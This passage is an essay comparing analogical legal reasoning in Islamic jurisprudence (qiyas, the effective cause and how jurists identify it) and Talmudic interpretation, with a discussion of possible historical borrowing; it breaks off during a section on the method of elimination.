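# Analogical reasoning in Islamic and Talmudic law as a model of precedent

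## Two legal traditions that extend rulings from case to case

Islamic and Jewish law both use analogy to extend a ruling from a case that an authoritative text settles to one that no text mentions. Muslim jurists call their principal method *qiyas*. The rabbis of the Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law and legal debate from late antiquity, used several methods, each with its own name. In both traditions, scholars did most of this reasoning, and much of their writing concerns when two cases are alike enough for the ruling in one to apply to the other.

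Both systems needed such methods because both rest on revelation. Wegner (1982), in *Islamic and Talmudic Jurisprudence*, points out that revealed laws are finite in number and cannot cover every future contingency. Where God is the only legitimate lawgiver, jurists cannot fill a gap with a law of their own; they have to show that the old rules already cover the new case. The Torah also regulates conduct through individual cases and leaves the general concepts unstated, according to a German introduction to Talmudic method on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. A jurist therefore has to reason from one particular to another in a way that other jurists can accept as more than his private opinion.

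An Islamic example starts from a hadith (a report of something Muhammad said or did) in which he forbids a judge to decide between two people while angry. Al-Bukhari (d. 870) and Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj (d. 875), who compiled the two most respected hadith collections, both transmit it. Anger is the only condition in the report, but jurists reasoned that it matters because it keeps a judge from giving the case his full attention. Severe hunger, thirst or pain has the same effect, so a judge in any of these states should put off the hearing. Some jurists also concluded that a judge may decide a case while slightly angry if the anger does not disturb his thinking.

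In the Jewish example, Exodus 21:33–34 requires a person who opens or digs a pit and leaves it uncovered to compensate the owner of an ox or a donkey that falls in. Mishnah Bava Kamma 5:7 extends the rule to all other domestic animals, and to wild animals and birds. It explains that the verse mentions only the ox and the donkey because Scripture describes what usually happens. Jewish Virtual Library's *Jewish and Islamic Law, a Comparative Review* lists this idea among the general principles of interpretation from the school of Rabbi Ishmael, a second-century sage. But under the preceding paragraph of the Mishnah, the person responsible for the pit pays for the animal but not for the gear on its back.

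In each example, someone has to decide which words of the source set the scope of the rule and which only describe the case that happened to come up. Most of the technical rules and concepts in both traditions are used to make that decision.

### The Islamic sources and schools

Muhammad began his mission around 610. The first source of Islamic law is the Qur'an, which Muslims hold to be God's word to him. It contains relatively few legal provisions, and early Muslims kept Arabian customary law in force wherever the Qur'an did not override it. The second source is the Sunna, the Prophet's normative practice, which jurists know through reports called hadith. Each hadith has a chain of named transmitters, and scholars grade hadith partly by the quality of the chain. The third source is consensus (*ijma*), the agreement of the jurists.

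Qiyas is the fourth source. Rabbani's *What Is Legal Analogy (Qiyas)?* defines it as deriving a ruling for an issue that has no specific text, through a legal basis it shares with an established text. This shared basis is called the effective cause (*illa*). In the angry judge's case, it is the disturbance of his mind. All four surviving Sunni schools accept qiyas, though a minority of literalist jurists rejected it. According to Search for Beauty's *The Islamic Legal Tradition* (2012), Shi'i jurists recognise reason as a source in place of qiyas.

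A school (*madhhab*) is a lasting tradition of jurists with shared doctrine and method. The Hanafi school developed at Kufa in Iraq and the Maliki school at Medina, around Malik (d. 795). The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools are named after al-Shafi'i (767–820) and Ahmad ibn Hanbal (d. 855). These scholars produced *fiqh*, law as jurists work it out. In *Islamic Legal Methodology*, Kazemi-Moussavi and Mavani (2023) distinguish fiqh from the Sharia, the divine law itself, which fiqh can only fallibly approximate. *Usul al-fiqh*, the "roots" of fiqh, is the theory of how to derive a ruling from the sources.

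Early analogies could be loose. Wegner gives the case of theft, for which the Qur'an prescribes amputation of the hand. Some jurists proposed that the penalty apply only to thefts of at least five dirhams (silver coins), because a hand has five fingers. The argument failed to displace local custom, which set the minimum at ten dirhams in Kufa and three in Medina. Jurists then successfully used another analogy to set the minimum bride-price at the same sums, reasoning that a bride should receive at least as much for her virginity as a thief must steal to lose his hand. They also relied on *ra'y*, a scholar's individual view of the case, which followed no fixed form of argument.

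Al-Shafi'i set out to regulate this practice. He studied under Malik in Medina, debated Hanafi jurists in Iraq, and finished his *Risala*, the earliest known treatise on the sources of law and their relations, in Egypt between 815 and 820. There he named the Qur'an, the Sunna, consensus and qiyas as the grounds of legal authority, and he preferred qiyas to ra'y. Wegner's plausible explanation is that scholars who each apply their own judgement seldom agree, and shared rules of inference make agreement more likely. The *Risala* does not yet contain the mature theory, and most of the detailed analysis of analogy came from later authors. Kazemi-Moussavi and Mavani call its scheme rudimentary and quote the historian Robert Gleave, who sees it as an attempt at a typology of interpretive methods that later authors elaborated.

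### The Jewish sources and rules

Jewish law, or *halakha* (the word also means any single binding rule), begins with the Torah, the five books of Moses. According to Wegner's summary, critical scholars date its composition between the tenth and fifth centuries BCE. The rabbis placed an oral law beside the written Torah. Rabbi Judah the Prince edited the basic code of this oral law, the Mishnah, about 200 CE and arranged it by subject in six divisions. Generations of rabbis in Palestine and Babylonia then debated the Mishnah paragraph by paragraph. Their discussions form the Gemara, and the Mishnah and Gemara together make up a Talmud.

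There are two Talmuds. Scholars usually think the Jerusalem Talmud, a work of the Palestinian rabbis, was completed around 400 CE. The Babylonian Talmud, which is longer and later became more authoritative in practice, took shape in the fifth and sixth centuries. Its study centred on the academies of Sura and Pumbedita, in what is now Iraq, which flourished from the third century to the tenth.

Tradition credits Hillel, a sage of the first century BCE, with seven rules for interpreting Scripture, and Rabbi Ishmael with an expanded list of thirteen, which stands at the head of the Sifra, an early rabbinic commentary on Leviticus. Some of the rules deal with general and specific terms or with the context of a verse. Four forms of inference, three of them from these lists, link one case or passage to another:

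- *Kal va-chomer* ("light and heavy") is the a fortiori inference, from a lighter case to a graver one or the reverse.
- *Binyan av* ("building a father") treats one or more scriptural cases as the model for others like them.
- *Gezerah shavah* joins two passages through a word or phrase that they share, and carries a ruling from one to the other.
- *Hekkesh* joins two subjects because they stand side by side in Scripture, and gives them the same treatment.

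Kal va-chomer and binyan av depend on the content of the cases, for example on how grave a duty is or what several kinds of damage have in common, while gezerah shavah and hekkesh depend on wording and placement. In a story in the Babylonian Talmud (Pesachim 66a), Hillel uses both kinds of argument on the same problem. One year the eve of Passover fell on a Sabbath, and nobody knew whether the Passover sacrifice, which involves work that the Sabbath laws forbid, should go ahead. Everyone knew that the priests brought the daily sacrifice even on the Sabbath. Hillel noted that the Torah requires each of the two sacrifices "in its appointed time" and inferred by gezerah shavah that the phrase has the same force in both places. He also argued by kal va-chomer that if the daily sacrifice overrides the Sabbath, the weightier Passover sacrifice surely does too. The Passover sacrifice is weightier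 because omitting it brings *karet*, the divine punishment of being "cut off", while omitting the daily one does not.

Both routes lead to the same conclusion, but the rabbis trusted them differently. Anyone may construct a kal va-chomer on his own authority, but a gezerah shavah counts only if a scholar has received it from his teachers. The introduction on Sefaria explains this restriction by saying that analogy yields only probability, so tradition supplies the confirmation that experience supplies in science. The restriction may also exist because a text as long as the Torah repeats so many words that, without some check, an ingenious reader could connect almost any two laws.

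Hekkesh works in a similar way. Deuteronomy 6:7 commands Israelites to speak of God's words "when you lie down and when you rise". In tractate Berakhot (4b), the rabbis infer from this pairing that certain rules for reciting the Shema, the central declaration of faith, are alike at night and in the morning. Hekkesh appears in neither list, and Wegner reports that nobody has adequately explained its absence from Rabbi Ishmael's thirteen.

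The wording rules are based on the assumption that every phrase and juxtaposition in a text is deliberate. That assumption is reasonable for divine speech but not for most human records, so the content rules are a better general model of precedent.

The evidence is mixed on how far these rules produced new law. Jewish Virtual Library describes the early rabbinic commentaries on the Torah's laws as an effort to "prove" that the written law already embodies the oral. Kazemi-Moussavi and Mavani cite Rumee Ahmed's similar judgement that writers on Islamic legal theory cared less about discovering rulings than about justifying them. In the Jerusalem Talmud's version of the Hillel story, his listeners reject his arguments one after another and accept the ruling only when he swears that he heard it from his teachers, Shemaya and Avtalyon. It is therefore safer to treat the rules as standards for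 defending a ruling before other scholars than as a record of how scholars first reached it. Muslim jurists wrote treatises on their method, whereas the sages of the Talmud, as the study *Talmudic law* observes, made almost no general statements about their work, so later readers have to reconstruct their theory from their arguments.

### How common-law precedent differs

In the common law, which grew up in the English courts, the base case is an earlier court decision. A higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, and lawyers search the judges' written reasons for the *ratio decidendi*, the ground on which the decision rested. A later court may distinguish the case, and a sufficiently senior one may overrule it. For a Muslim jurist or a rabbi, the base case is typically a verse or a transmitted saying, which no court can overrule. It often comes without reasons, so the jurist has to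 supply the ground himself. According to Jewish Virtual Library, both systems were built more by scholars than by judicial precedent. The *qadi*, the Muslim judge, generally owed his post to the ruler, might know little law and had to consult those who knew more. No higher court heard appeals from his judgment. Jewish courts of three, 23 or 71 judges required their members to be learned and often allowed an appeal. Jewish law counts precedent among its sources, but without the common law's strict chain of binding authority.

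### The question of historical influence

Scholars have long argued over whether the resemblance between the two traditions reflects borrowing. Schacht (1950), in *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence*, derived the word qiyas from the Hebrew hekkesh. Wegner went further and matched all four Islamic sources with Talmudic counterparts: Qur'an with Torah, Sunna with Mishnah, juristic consensus with rabbinic consensus, and qiyas with hekkesh. She stresses that early Iraqi jurists had the opportunity to borrow, since Kufa lay close to the Talmudic academies at Sura and Pumbedita, and converts among the jurists spoke the Aramaic of the Talmud. She also notes that parallels to al-Shafi'i's main innovations occur in Berakhot, the Talmud's first tractate, nearly all of them in its opening chapter. She calls the evidence circumstantial.

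Her linguistic argument is her most specific and perhaps her weakest. She proposes that an Arabic reader saw *maqqish*, the Talmudic term for drawing an analogy, in a text without vowel signs, mistook its root, and so coined qiyas. This depends on a written text, but Salaymeh (2022), in *On the limits of intertextuality in Jewish and Islamic legal traditions*, objects to such linear accounts of textual borrowing because people in this period normally composed and transmitted their learning orally. Schacht and Wegner also hold that the Arabic root lacks an original concrete meaning, yet Arabic manuals of legal theory commonly explain qiyas as measuring one thing against another, as a tailor measures cloth.

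Similar forms of argument in Islamic and Talmudic law do not by themselves show that one borrowed from the other. Schacht found the a fortiori inference in al-Shafi'i and his Iraqi predecessors, so Jewish Virtual Library goes too far, at least for this inference, in calling the rabbinic rules unparalleled in Muslim legal literature. But Schacht also found it in Theodore Abu Qurra, a Christian contemporary of al-Shafi'i, and the legal historian David Daube traced several of Hillel's rules to Hellenistic rhetoric. A common stock of argument could account for much of the overlap. A list of four sources of law is not distinctive either. According to the abstract of *The Four Sources of Law in Zoroastrian and Islamic Jurisprudence*, the law of pre-Islamic Persia also had one, with "minimal, at best" influence on Islamic legal theory.

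Islamic influence on Jewish law is easier to document than the reverse. David's *Legal Comparability and Cultural Identity* shows that Jewish jurists drew heavily on Islamic legal thought from the ninth century to the twelfth. Saadiah Gaon (d. 942), head of the academy at Sura, and Samuel ben Hofni (d. 1013) adopted the Islamic terms "roots" and "branches" for analogy, along with parts of the theory behind it.

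Opinion on the earlier period is divided. An essay from the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals calls a large Islamic debt to rabbinic learning "almost beyond doubt", while some modern Muslim writers deny that qiyas was borrowed at all. David warns that the search for influences has often been used to argue that the older tradition is superior. On the published evidence, the two scholarly worlds were certainly in contact, and qiyas may derive from a Talmudic model, but this is unproven. Contact alone weakens the inference that the two legal cultures arrived at similar methods independently and that any law built from cases would therefore do the same.

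## The parts of a qiyas and the conditions on each

A qiyas has four parts: a base case, the ruling on it, a new case that has no ruling of its own, and an effective cause that both cases share. According to the Arabic textbook *Science of the Principles of Jurisprudence*, the two cases must be equal in the cause, because a ruling exists wherever its cause exists.

A "case" in this theory is a kind of act. The jurist asks whether drinking date wine is lawful, and leaves a judge to decide what a particular man drank. Rahman and Iqbal (2016), in *Unfolding Parallel Reasoning in Islamic Jurisprudence (I)*, think this makes qiyas radically different from American reasoning by precedent, which starts from the acts of individuals. The difference is probably smaller, since a common-law court also has to describe an earlier dispute as an instance of some general type before it can follow the decision.

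### The inference as a schema

With its premises written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The base case has ruling R.
2. The base case has feature C.
3. C is the effective cause of R, so whatever has C has R.
4. The new case has C.
5. No text or consensus gives the new case a different ruling.
6. Therefore the new case has R.

Rahman and Iqbal reconstruct in modern logic the system of Abu Ishaq al-Shirazi (d. 1083), a Shafi'i jurist who wrote manuals of legal theory and disputation. They point out that the final step uses only the general rule ("whatever has C has R") and the fact that the new case has C. The jurist uses the two facts about the base case only to find that rule. Rahman and Iqbal therefore describe this kind of qiyas as a deduction combined with a search, rather than an analogy based on resemblance.

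Nearly all the difficulty in qiyas lies in getting from one case to a general rule. A ban on grape wine is compatible with a rule against grape drinks, fermented drinks, red drinks or intoxicating drinks, and each rule gives different results for new cases. This difficulty bears on an old argument over whether qiyas is a product of human reason. As Chellan (2019) reports in *Masālik al-ʿIllah in the Convention of Qiyās*, some jurists, from al-Karkhi (d. 952) to al-Shawkani (d. 1834), held that qiyas merely transfers a ruling that a text has already established. Chellan replies that identifying the cause takes a great deal of human reasoning. Both sides have a point, because deducing a ruling from the general rule adds nothing new, but the jurist must supply that rule unless the text states the cause.

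Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (d. 1044) also recognised a negative form, in which the new case lacks the effective cause C, so the ruling R of the base case does not apply to it. This form needs a stronger premise than the positive one, because C must be the only cause of R. If R can have another cause, it may still apply when C is absent.

### Grape wine and other drinks

The standard teaching example is wine. Qur'an 5:90 tells believers to avoid *khamr*, which in its narrow sense means grape wine. The new case is *nabidh*, a drink of dates or raisins steeped in water, which ferments if it stands long enough. The base case is grape wine, the ruling is prohibition, and the proposed cause is that the drink intoxicates. Fermented nabidh intoxicates too, so it is also unlawful.

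Kamali (1996), in *Methodological Issues in Islamic Jurisprudence*, extends the example to heroin, where the cause is even more evident than in wine. Shafi'i jurists count this a fortiori step as a form of qiyas, but Hanafis object that it only applies the existing text.

Abu Hanifa (d. 767), for whom the Hanafi school is named, did not accept the basic argument about nabidh either. He confined khamr to the fermented juice of raw grapes. A Muslim may not drink even a drop of it, and anyone who does incurs the fixed penalty, drunk or sober. For drinks made from honey or grain, and for cooked date or raisin drinks, he prohibited only drinking to the point of intoxication.

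Abu Hanifa denied that intoxication is the effective cause of the total ban on grape wine. He reasoned that a single sip intoxicates nobody yet is still unlawful, so the ban must rest on the substance itself, and a ban on one substance does not carry over to another. The other schools answered that the cause is the drink's capacity to intoxicate, which even a sip has. Abu Hanifa's student al-Shaybani (d. 805) sided with them, and later Hanafis generally followed al-Shaybani. Both sides agreed on the verse and the chemistry but disagreed about how to describe the relevant feature, and that small difference decided whether a cup of weak date wine was lawful.

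The example is better for teaching the method than for showing how the ban spread. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj's hadith collection contains a report that every intoxicant is khamr. A jurist who relies on that report already has a text covering date wine, so he needs no analogy.

### Conditions on the cases and the cause

The ruling on the base case must rest on a text or on consensus, and in a formal disputation it must rest on evidence that both sides accept. Jurists disagreed over whether a ruling derived by analogy could serve as the base for another analogy. The ruling also must not be a privilege given to only one person, such as Muhammad's permission to have more than four wives.

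The new case must have no ruling in the texts, and it must contain the cause in the same form or at least the same general kind. Intoxication, for example, takes the same form in date wine and grape wine. Jurists extended retaliation from killing to the loss of a limb because both, though different injuries, were offences against the body. The ruling must also be the same in both cases, so a prohibition in the base case cannot become a discouragement in the new one.

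Most of the theory concerns the cause, which has four usual conditions. First, the cause must be observable. A sale depends on the consent of both parties, but consent is a state of mind, so jurists made the sale's validity depend on the spoken offer and acceptance. Second, the cause must be determinate, meaning it does not vary much from one person or situation to another.

The third condition is suitability, an intelligible fit between the cause and a purpose of the law. Intoxication is a suitable cause for banning wine because it harms the mind, which the law is known to protect, whereas wine's colour and taste give no reason to ban it. According to Al-Badawi (2026), in *The Theory of the Generality of the Cause According to Imam al-Ghazali*, the Shafi'i theorist al-Ghazali (d. 1111) tied the reach of a cause to its suitability, its consistency and the customary practice of the Lawgiver.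 However, Wahb (2024), in *From Gold to Paper*, notes that legal theorists accepted some causes whose rationale nobody could discern.

Finally, the cause must be able to occur outside the base case. An analogy from grape wine to date wine cannot rest on a feature that only grape wine could have. Jurists disagreed, however, about whether such a feature could count as the cause of a ruling at all.

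### Causes that cannot extend

The dispute arose over *riba*, unlawful gain from certain exchanges and loans. In a well-known hadith, Muhammad lists six goods: gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt. Two people who trade one of these goods for the same good must exchange equal amounts and deliver on the spot. If the goods differ, the amounts may differ, but delivery must still be immediate.

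Jurists who wanted to extend the rule had to say what it was about these goods that mattered. For gold and silver, the Hanafis chose the fact that people sell them by weight. Copper and iron also sell by weight, so the rule extends to them. The Shafi'is chose the role of gold and silver as the materials in which people set prices. In their view no other good had that role, so the cause stopped where the text stopped. (They treated the four foods separately. There the cause is that people eat them, and it extends to other foods.)

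The Hanafis objected that a confined cause is redundant. The hadith already prohibits unequal exchanges of gold, so naming a cause that applies only to gold adds no ruling. According to a note by Wahb, they rejected a confined cause only when a jurist had inferred it, and accepted one that a text or consensus established.

Most Shafi'i theorists accepted confined causes, and they gave several replies. One was that knowing the cause helps people see why the rule is appropriate and may encourage them to obey it. Abu al-Tayyib al-Tabari (d. 1058) argued that a confined cause distinguishes its case from others that look similar, while an extending cause groups similar cases together. He also objected to weight as a cause because merchants may weigh a good in one region and count it in another, which makes weight less consistent than the Shafi'i candidate. Al-Nawawi (d. 1277) added that something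 with the same cause might appear in the future, and jurists would need to know the cause to recognize it.

Al-Nawawi's reply is useful but does not quite address the confined cause, because a cause that may one day extend is confined only by present circumstances. Al-Juwayni (d. 1085), al-Ghazali's teacher, had already objected that treating a confined cause this way contradicts its being confined. Al-Tabari's reply is stronger. By making price-setting the cause, the Shafi'is ruled out weight, and so left people free to trade copper for copper in unequal amounts. A confined cause therefore does affect new cases, by excluding them from the ruling.

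The question arose in practice with *fulus*, the copper coins people used for small purchases. Most Shafi'is excluded them from the rule because copper rarely served as the main currency. A minority in Greater Khurasan, where trade in fulus was common, applied the rule to them. Some modern writers compare paper money to fulus and conclude that certain interest-based transactions are permissible. Wahb argues against reading the school this way, since its jurists had relied on the economic dominance of gold and silver and not only on their physical properties.

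### Why the cause is not the wisdom

The second condition, that a cause be determinate, has its largest effect in the rules on fasting. Qur'an 2:184–185 lets anyone who is ill or on a journey during Ramadan postpone the fast to other days. The concession for travellers is meant to spare them hardship, but hardship is not determinate, so jurists made the journey the effective cause and called the relief from hardship its wisdom (*hikma*). A merchant who travels in comfort may therefore postpone his fast, while a labourer who carries loads all day in the heat of his own town may not. If fasting threatens the labourer with real harm, he may break the fast under a separate rule on necessity.

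The reason is that hardship has no fixed measure. It depends on the person's strength, the weather and the work, and often only the person concerned knows how bad it is. But other people can check whether someone has left town and how far he has gone. Kamali cites al-Ghazali for the general principle that the benefit determines the ruling, but that observable attributes stand in for the benefit because it may be hidden.

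Using the journey as the cause makes the law more predictable. A traveller knows in advance that he may postpone the fast, he does not have to prove that he is suffering, and two jurists who hear the same facts should give the same answer. Some uncertainty remains because the Hanafis set the minimum distance at three days' travel and the other schools at about two. But jurists can settle a distance once for everybody, which they could not do with a degree of exhaustion.

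The rule gives relief to some people who do not need it and withholds it from others who do. Analogy cannot extend the relief to people who do heavy labour, because heavy labour is not travel.

Kamali thinks the damage went further. In his account, the Companions, Muhammad's immediate followers, reasoned from the benefit that a law served, but Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists later replaced that benefit with a technical cause. Analogy then reached only near replicas of the base case, where it was hardly needed. He also complains that later jurists used doubtful analogies to prohibit transactions that met popular needs. These criticisms are in tension, since the first is that analogy extended the law too little and the second is that it extended the law too much. Kamali argues for reform and does not count cases, so his account shows what can go wrong more than how often it did.

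Some jurists did allow reasoning from the wisdom. Kamali attributes this to the Malikis and Hanbalis, who did not require the wisdom to be constant or evident as long as it was suitable and agreed with the Lawgiver's objective. Al-Shatibi (d. 1388), a Maliki theorist of the purposes of the law, went further and identified the cause with the benefit itself. Al-Amidi (d. 1233), a Shafi'i, took the middle position that a wisdom may serve as the cause if it is itself observable and determinate.

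Al-Amidi's concession is narrow because it covers only a wisdom that is observable and determinate, and a wisdom is usually disqualified for failing those two conditions. Hardship fails both, so under his rule the labourer still has to fast.

The distinction between a rule's cause and the wisdom behind it matters more in some examples than in others. Kamali treats intoxication as the cause of the ban on wine and loss of reason as the wisdom behind it, and these two almost always occur together. A journey and hardship, however, often occur separately. The example of the angry judge falls somewhere between. The cause in that case is his disturbed mind, which is harder to observe than anger and closer to the purpose of the rule, so each judge had to decide whether his own mind was clear enough to hear the case.

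### Al-Shirazi's three kinds of qiyas

In the arguments so far, the jurist knows the cause, or at least claims to. Al-Shirazi also classified arguments for cases where the jurist does not. In Rahman and Iqbal's reading, his system has three kinds of qiyas, each supporting its conclusion less strongly than the one before.

The strongest form of qiyas is *qiyas al-illa*, qiyas by cause, which follows the schema above. Its conclusion is as secure as the evidence for the cause. If a text or a consensus states the cause, there is little room for doubt. If the jurist inferred the cause from the wording, or proposed it as a hypothesis after ruling out other candidates, the general rule is only probable, and so is everything he derives from it.

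In *qiyas al-dalala*, qiyas by indication, the jurist relies on a sign that the ruling applies, without knowing its cause. Usually the sign is another ruling that both cases share. For example, Muslims prostrate themselves when they recite or hear certain verses of the Qur'an. Shafi'is argued that this prostration is not obligatory, because a rider may perform it on his mount, as he may perform voluntary prayers but not obligatory ones. The jurist infers that the prostration is voluntary from this permission, which is a sign of voluntary prayers but not what makes them voluntary.

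A second form of indication compares two pairs of rulings. A Muslim husband can validly divorce his wife and can validly pronounce *zihar*, an oath comparing her to his mother that bars him from intercourse with her until he makes expiation. A non-Muslim husband under Muslim rule can validly divorce, so Shafi'is concluded that his zihar is valid too. They assumed that the two powers have the same underlying reason, without saying what it is. Hanafis rejected the conclusion, and could consistently do so by holding that zihar, unlike divorce, depends on the ability to perform a religious expiation.

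The weakest kind is *qiyas al-shabah*, qiyas by resemblance, where the two cases share properties but the jurist cannot show that any of them produces the ruling. The stock example is whether someone who unlawfully kills a slave owes the fixed blood money for a free person or the market value of lost property. The slave resembles a free person in being human, but he resembles livestock in that an owner can sell him, leave him to heirs or give him as an endowment. Jurists who used this argument found more resemblances to property and awarded the market value, even when it exceeded a free person's blood money.

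The result depends on which properties the jurist lists and on treating them as equally important. The argument doesn't show that being saleable matters more than being human to compensation for a death. A jurist who knows the cause needs only one shared feature and can ignore any differences, but one who doesn't know it has to weigh similarities against differences without a rule for doing so.

The boundaries between the kinds are not entirely clear. Some jurists used "resemblance" as another name for indication, and Walter Young, whose study of Islamic disputation Rahman and Iqbal rely on, reads al-Shirazi as distinguishing two main kinds rather than three. The order of strength is the same either way. Jurists also disagreed over whether to accept resemblance at all, and those who did used it only when they could not construct a stronger analogy.

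## How Muslim jurists search for the effective cause

To argue from a cause rather than from resemblance, a jurist has to show which feature of the base case its ruling depends on. Theorists called the accepted ways of showing this *masalik al-illa*, the "routes to the cause", but never agreed on their number. Chellan counts seven in al-Amidi, nine in al-Baydawi (d. 1286) and ten in Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210), a Shafi'i theorist. The routes that rely on the words of a text or on the agreement of jurists rank highest. Those that rely on the jurist's own reasoning rank lower and caused far more disagreement.

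### Causes that a text gives or hints at

The best evidence of an effective cause is a text in which God or the Prophet gives the reason for a ruling. Al-Razi called such a text decisive when its wording can only express a reason, as with "because of" or "for this cause". In one hadith, Muhammad explains that people must ask permission before entering a house because of what they might see. A jurist can infer that the rule also forbids peering in from outside through a gap in the door. In another hadith, Muhammad says he had restricted how people kept sacrificial meat only because a caravan of needy people had come to town. The restriction ended when that reason no longer applied.

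Other wording makes a reason only probable, because the Arabic particle it contains has several uses. Muhammad said that a cat does not make water unclean, and that "indeed" (*inna*) it is one of the creatures that go around among people. Most jurists read the second half of the sentence as the reason for the first, which would let them extend the ruling to other animals that people cannot keep out of their houses. Al-Abyari (d. 1219), a Maliki, objected that *inna* only adds emphasis. Sadr al-Shari'a (d. 1346), a Hanafi, agreed with him about the particle but thought that the context still made the reason clear.

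A textual hint (*ima*) points to the cause without any word that expresses a reason. The jurist argues that the speaker would have had no point in mentioning a feature unless it were the cause. People once asked Muhammad whether they could trade fresh dates for an equal quantity of dried ones. He asked whether fresh dates lose weight as they dry, and when they said yes, he told them not to make the trade. His question would have been pointless if the weight loss did not matter, so jurists took the weight loss to be the cause of the prohibition. The same reasoning applies to trading fresh grapes for raisins.

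A hint can mislead, because consecutive statements are often about unrelated things. Chellan follows a survey of the routes by the Yemeni jurist al-Shawkani, who imagines a student interrupting a lesson to announce that the sultan has died. The teacher tells him to go on reading. The instruction follows the news, but the sultan's death is not the reason for it. Al-Juwayni and al-Ghazali guarded against such mistakes by requiring that the hinted feature also make sense as a reason. Al-Razi reported that most jurists did not require this.

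### Causes that consensus settles

If the jurists of the community agree on the cause of a ruling, a later jurist may not propose another. Qur'an 4:6 tells guardians to test orphans and to hand over their property once they show sound judgement. Jurists agreed that the child's immaturity is the cause of the guardianship, and some then extended guardianship from the child's property to the child's marriage. Class notes on Sunni methods from Iqra Online, an Islamic studies website, also list the cause in the angry judge's case as one established by agreement.

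Sometimes jurists agreed that a ruling had a cause that extends to new cases, but not on what that cause was. For example, each school named a different cause for the ruling on the four foods in the hadith about unequal exchange. This kind of agreement permits an analogy, but jurists must still identify the cause before they can draw one.

Some theorists ranked consensus above an explicit text, since a later text can cancel an earlier one but nothing can cancel a consensus. Others put the text first because consensus takes its authority from texts. Chellan leans towards the text, as jurists often claimed a consensus without tracing everyone who disagreed. It was also hard to settle whose agreement was needed, because the literalists who rejected qiyas did not join in any agreement about the causes of rulings. Al-Juwayni said these literalists were not part of the scholarly community, a view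 that al-Shawkani condemned as bigotry.

### Suitability

When neither a text nor a consensus supplies the cause, the jurist looks for a suitable feature, one that fits a purpose of the law. Al-Ghazali describes these purposes in *Shifāʾ al-ghalīl fī bayān al-shubah waʾl-mukhīl wa-masālik al-taʿlīl* (1971), a modern edition of his treatise on finding causes. A purpose may be religious or worldly, and serving it means securing a benefit or preventing a harm.

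Theorists derived the purposes from a survey of the law as a whole. The five standard purposes are the protection of religion, life, intellect, offspring and property, and some later authors added honour. Theorists classed the five as necessities. They ranked needs, such as being able to rent a house when one cannot buy it, below necessities, and refinements of conduct below needs.

Jurists can differ over whether a feature is suitable, because suitability depends on what seems reasonable. Al-Dabusi (d. 1039), a Hanafi, described a suitable feature as one that people of understanding would accept when they heard it. Since an opponent can always reply that he does not accept it, al-Dabusi concluded that suitability may guide the jurist who finds it but cannot bind anyone else. Al-Ghazali disagreed, arguing that an opponent's stubbornness no longer matters once a jurist has explained exactly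 how the feature serves a purpose of the law. His answer works only if the explanation can be checked against rulings that both sides accept, and his grades of suitability measure how far it can.

Theorists also asked how reliably a ruling has to achieve its purpose. A valid sale certainly achieves its purpose of transferring ownership. Retaliation for murder probably protects life, since it deters most people but not all. The penalty for drinking might deter only about half of those tempted. A marriage to a woman who cannot conceive is very unlikely to produce children, which jurists regarded as the main purpose of marriage. According to al-Zarkashi (d. 1392), a Shafi'i, many scholars refused to infer causes from connections as weak as the last two. Safi al-Din al-Hindi (d. 1315), also a Shafi'i, allowed exceptions as long as the feature usually served the purpose, so a comfortable traveller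 may still postpone the fast.

Hanafis sometimes applied a rule because its cause was present, even where this plainly failed to serve the rule's purpose. If a man in the east married a woman in the west and she became pregnant although the two had never met, Hanafis treated him as the father because they held that marriage is the cause of legal paternity. Most other jurists thought this defeated the purpose of the rule.

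### Al-Ghazali's grades of suitability

A clever jurist can invent a plausible purpose for almost any feature. Al-Ghazali and the theorists after him therefore graded suitable features by how much support each has elsewhere in the law.

The highest grade is the *effective* feature (*mu'aththir*). A feature belongs to this grade when a text or a consensus shows that this specific feature produces this specific ruling. Al-Ghazali's example is intoxication and the prohibition of drink. Since the link is already established, the jurist only has to establish that beer intoxicates.

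A feature is *agreeable* (*mula'im*) if no text or consensus names it as the cause, but the law elsewhere connects features of its general kind with rulings of the same general kind. For instance, a woman does not have to make up the prayers she misses while menstruating. Jurists proposed hardship as the cause, because the missed prayers would pile up every month. They supported this by pointing to the traveller, who shortens his prayers and never makes up the part he leaves out. The two hardships are different, but the law reduces prayer because of hardship in both cases.

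Agreeable features vary in strength, because "the same general kind" can be narrow or very broad. A full brother takes precedence over a half-brother in inheritance, and al-Ghazali notes that jurists gave him precedence as a marriage guardian as well. The feature is identical in the two cases, and only the rulings differ. The link is looser in the penalty for drinking, where both the features and the offences match only in a general way. After consulting the Prophet's Companions, the caliph Umar (d. 644) raised that penalty from forty lashes to eighty, the penalty for slander, reasoning that a drunk man is likely to slander someone. Al-Razi concluded that the more specific the match, and the more instances of it a jurist finds, the more confidence he may have in the cause.

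An *unusual* feature (*gharib*) fits one ruling but has no parallel in the rest of the law. For example, a killer does not inherit from his victim, perhaps because he tried to gain something by a wrongful act. Some jurists applied the same reasoning to a man who divorces his wife on his deathbed to disinherit her, and argued that she should inherit anyway. The only evidence for this proposed cause is the ruling about the killer. Al-Zarkashi reports that jurists unanimously rejected such features. Ibn al-Hajib (d. 1249), a Maliki, also reports unanimous rejection, but in a passage on features that no ruling supports, so the agreement may have been narrower than al-Zarkashi suggests.

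An *unrestricted* feature (*mursal*) serves a purpose of the law, but no particular ruling confirms or excludes it. Al-Ghazali accepted such a feature only if the interest at stake was a necessity, was certain, and concerned the whole Muslim community. His example is an enemy army advancing behind a shield of Muslim captives. The defenders may attack, even though they will kill captives, but only if more people would certainly die otherwise and the whole community is in danger. Ibn al-Hajib rejected unrestricted features altogether.

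The lowest grade is a feature that the law has *invalidated* (*mulgha*). Such a feature cannot be the cause, however sensible it seems, because a text contradicts it. For example, a man who has intercourse during the Ramadan fast must free a slave, or else fast for two months, or else feed sixty poor people. Some jurists held that a king who did so should have to fast for two months, because freeing a slave would cost him too little to deter him. This is sensible psychology, but other jurists refused to consider the argument because the hadith that sets the penalty makes no exception for the rich.

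### Elimination

In elimination (*sabr wa-taqsim*), the jurist lists the features that might be the cause and rules out the ones that fail. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia illustrates the method with a jurist who has not heard the hadith that every intoxicant is unlawful, or who doubts that it is genuine. He lists the features of grape wine: it comes from grapes, is liquid, is impure and intoxicates. He tests each one and keeps intoxication as the cause.

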